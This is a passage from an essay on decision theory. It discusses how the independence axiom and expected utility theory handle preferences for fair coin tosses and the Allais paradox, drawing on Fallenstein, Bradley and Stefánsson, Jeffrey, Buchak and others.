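Fallenstein supports this with another way of choosing. The parent could ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them behaved better, and might think the teacher equally likely to name either child. Few parents would be as happy with this as with a coin toss, although both methods give each child the same probability of getting the car. So a parent who cares about the method has rejected the assumption that only outcomes and their probabilities matter, unless the method is part of the outcome. In Fallenstein's view, the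 parent can have preferences about the fact that she assigned each child a probability of 50%, even though it isn't a fact about the world that each child had a 50% chance.

The finer description also helps when the child who loses the toss asks for another, arguing that the parent prefers a toss to just giving the car to the other child. Machina discussed a similar case, in which a mother has one treat and two children, and answered that the losing child has already had a chance. If the description of the outcome includes the first toss, the mother has no reason to want a second.

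Thornley defends Allais's preferences in a similar way. Winning nothing after a 99% chance of winning something may be more disappointing than winning nothing when that was likely all along, and if so, the two are different outcomes. *On The Independence Axiom* replies that this makes the axiom impossible to violate, since we could always add some feeling to the outcome. One commenter suggested a test in which the money goes to a charity and the person choosing never learns the result. A participant in the discussion said they would still prefer a certain million to the gamble in the first choice and the larger, less likely prize in the second, which disappointment can't explain. Nobody in the exchange knew of an experiment that had tested this.

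Bradley and Stefánsson accept that what might have been can matter, but they object to adding "fair" or "regretted" to an outcome without explaining what makes it so. They start from a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the worlds where it is true, weighted by their probabilities given that proposition. Jeffrey's theory doesn't assume independence, but in its usual form it still can't explain a preference for tossing the coin. If it makes no difference to the value of a child getting the car whether the parent tossed a coin first, the desirability of the toss is

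½ Des(older child gets the car) + ½ Des(younger child gets the car),

which can't be higher than both of the terms it averages.

Bradley and Stefánsson trace this to an assumption they call ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters. They reject it and assign utilities to combinations of an actual world and the worlds that would have been actual under various suppositions. "The older child gets the car, and the younger child would have got it if the coin had landed the other way" can then be more desirable than "the older child gets the car, and would have got it either way". Fairness and the regret in the Allais paradox are both treated as relations between what happened and what would have happened. Bradley and Stefánsson consider it an advantage that one theory covers both cases. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory can explain Allais's preferences,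 but it never ranks a lottery above its best prize, so it can't explain why someone would rather toss a coin than give the car to either child.

Bradley and Stefánsson prove that, given Jeffrey's other assumptions, an agent maximises expected utility if and only if it satisfies both ethical actualism and independence. They think neither is a reasonable demand, and conclude that rationality doesn't require maximising expected utility. Fallenstein could agree with them about the parent's preferences. They disagree mainly about whether to call those preferences expected utility maximisation, because Fallenstein includes in the outcome what Bradley and Stefánsson treat as a fact about other possible worlds.

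Bradley and Stefánsson's combinations look like Dai's lists, but with one world marked as actual. The mark matters to someone who feels regret only if she loses. Dai's agent doesn't need the mark, because it chooses a policy before it knows which world is actual and never revises that policy.

If everything is put into one world, completeness requires an agent to rank some lotteries that are impossible to carry out. "The older child gets the car after a fair toss" can be an outcome, but no parent can bring it about with certainty, because the toss would then not be fair. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries include one that gives this outcome probability 1, and completeness requires the parent to rank it. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki's physician has to rank similarly unattainable policies. Schwarz observes that such lotteries may not be well defined if there are no limits on what an agent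 may care about. An agent with no preferences about them violates the axioms, but need never make a bad series of choices as a result. Lists of worlds avoid this difficulty in the parent's case, because she can bring about any of the four pairs for certain by choosing the right policy.
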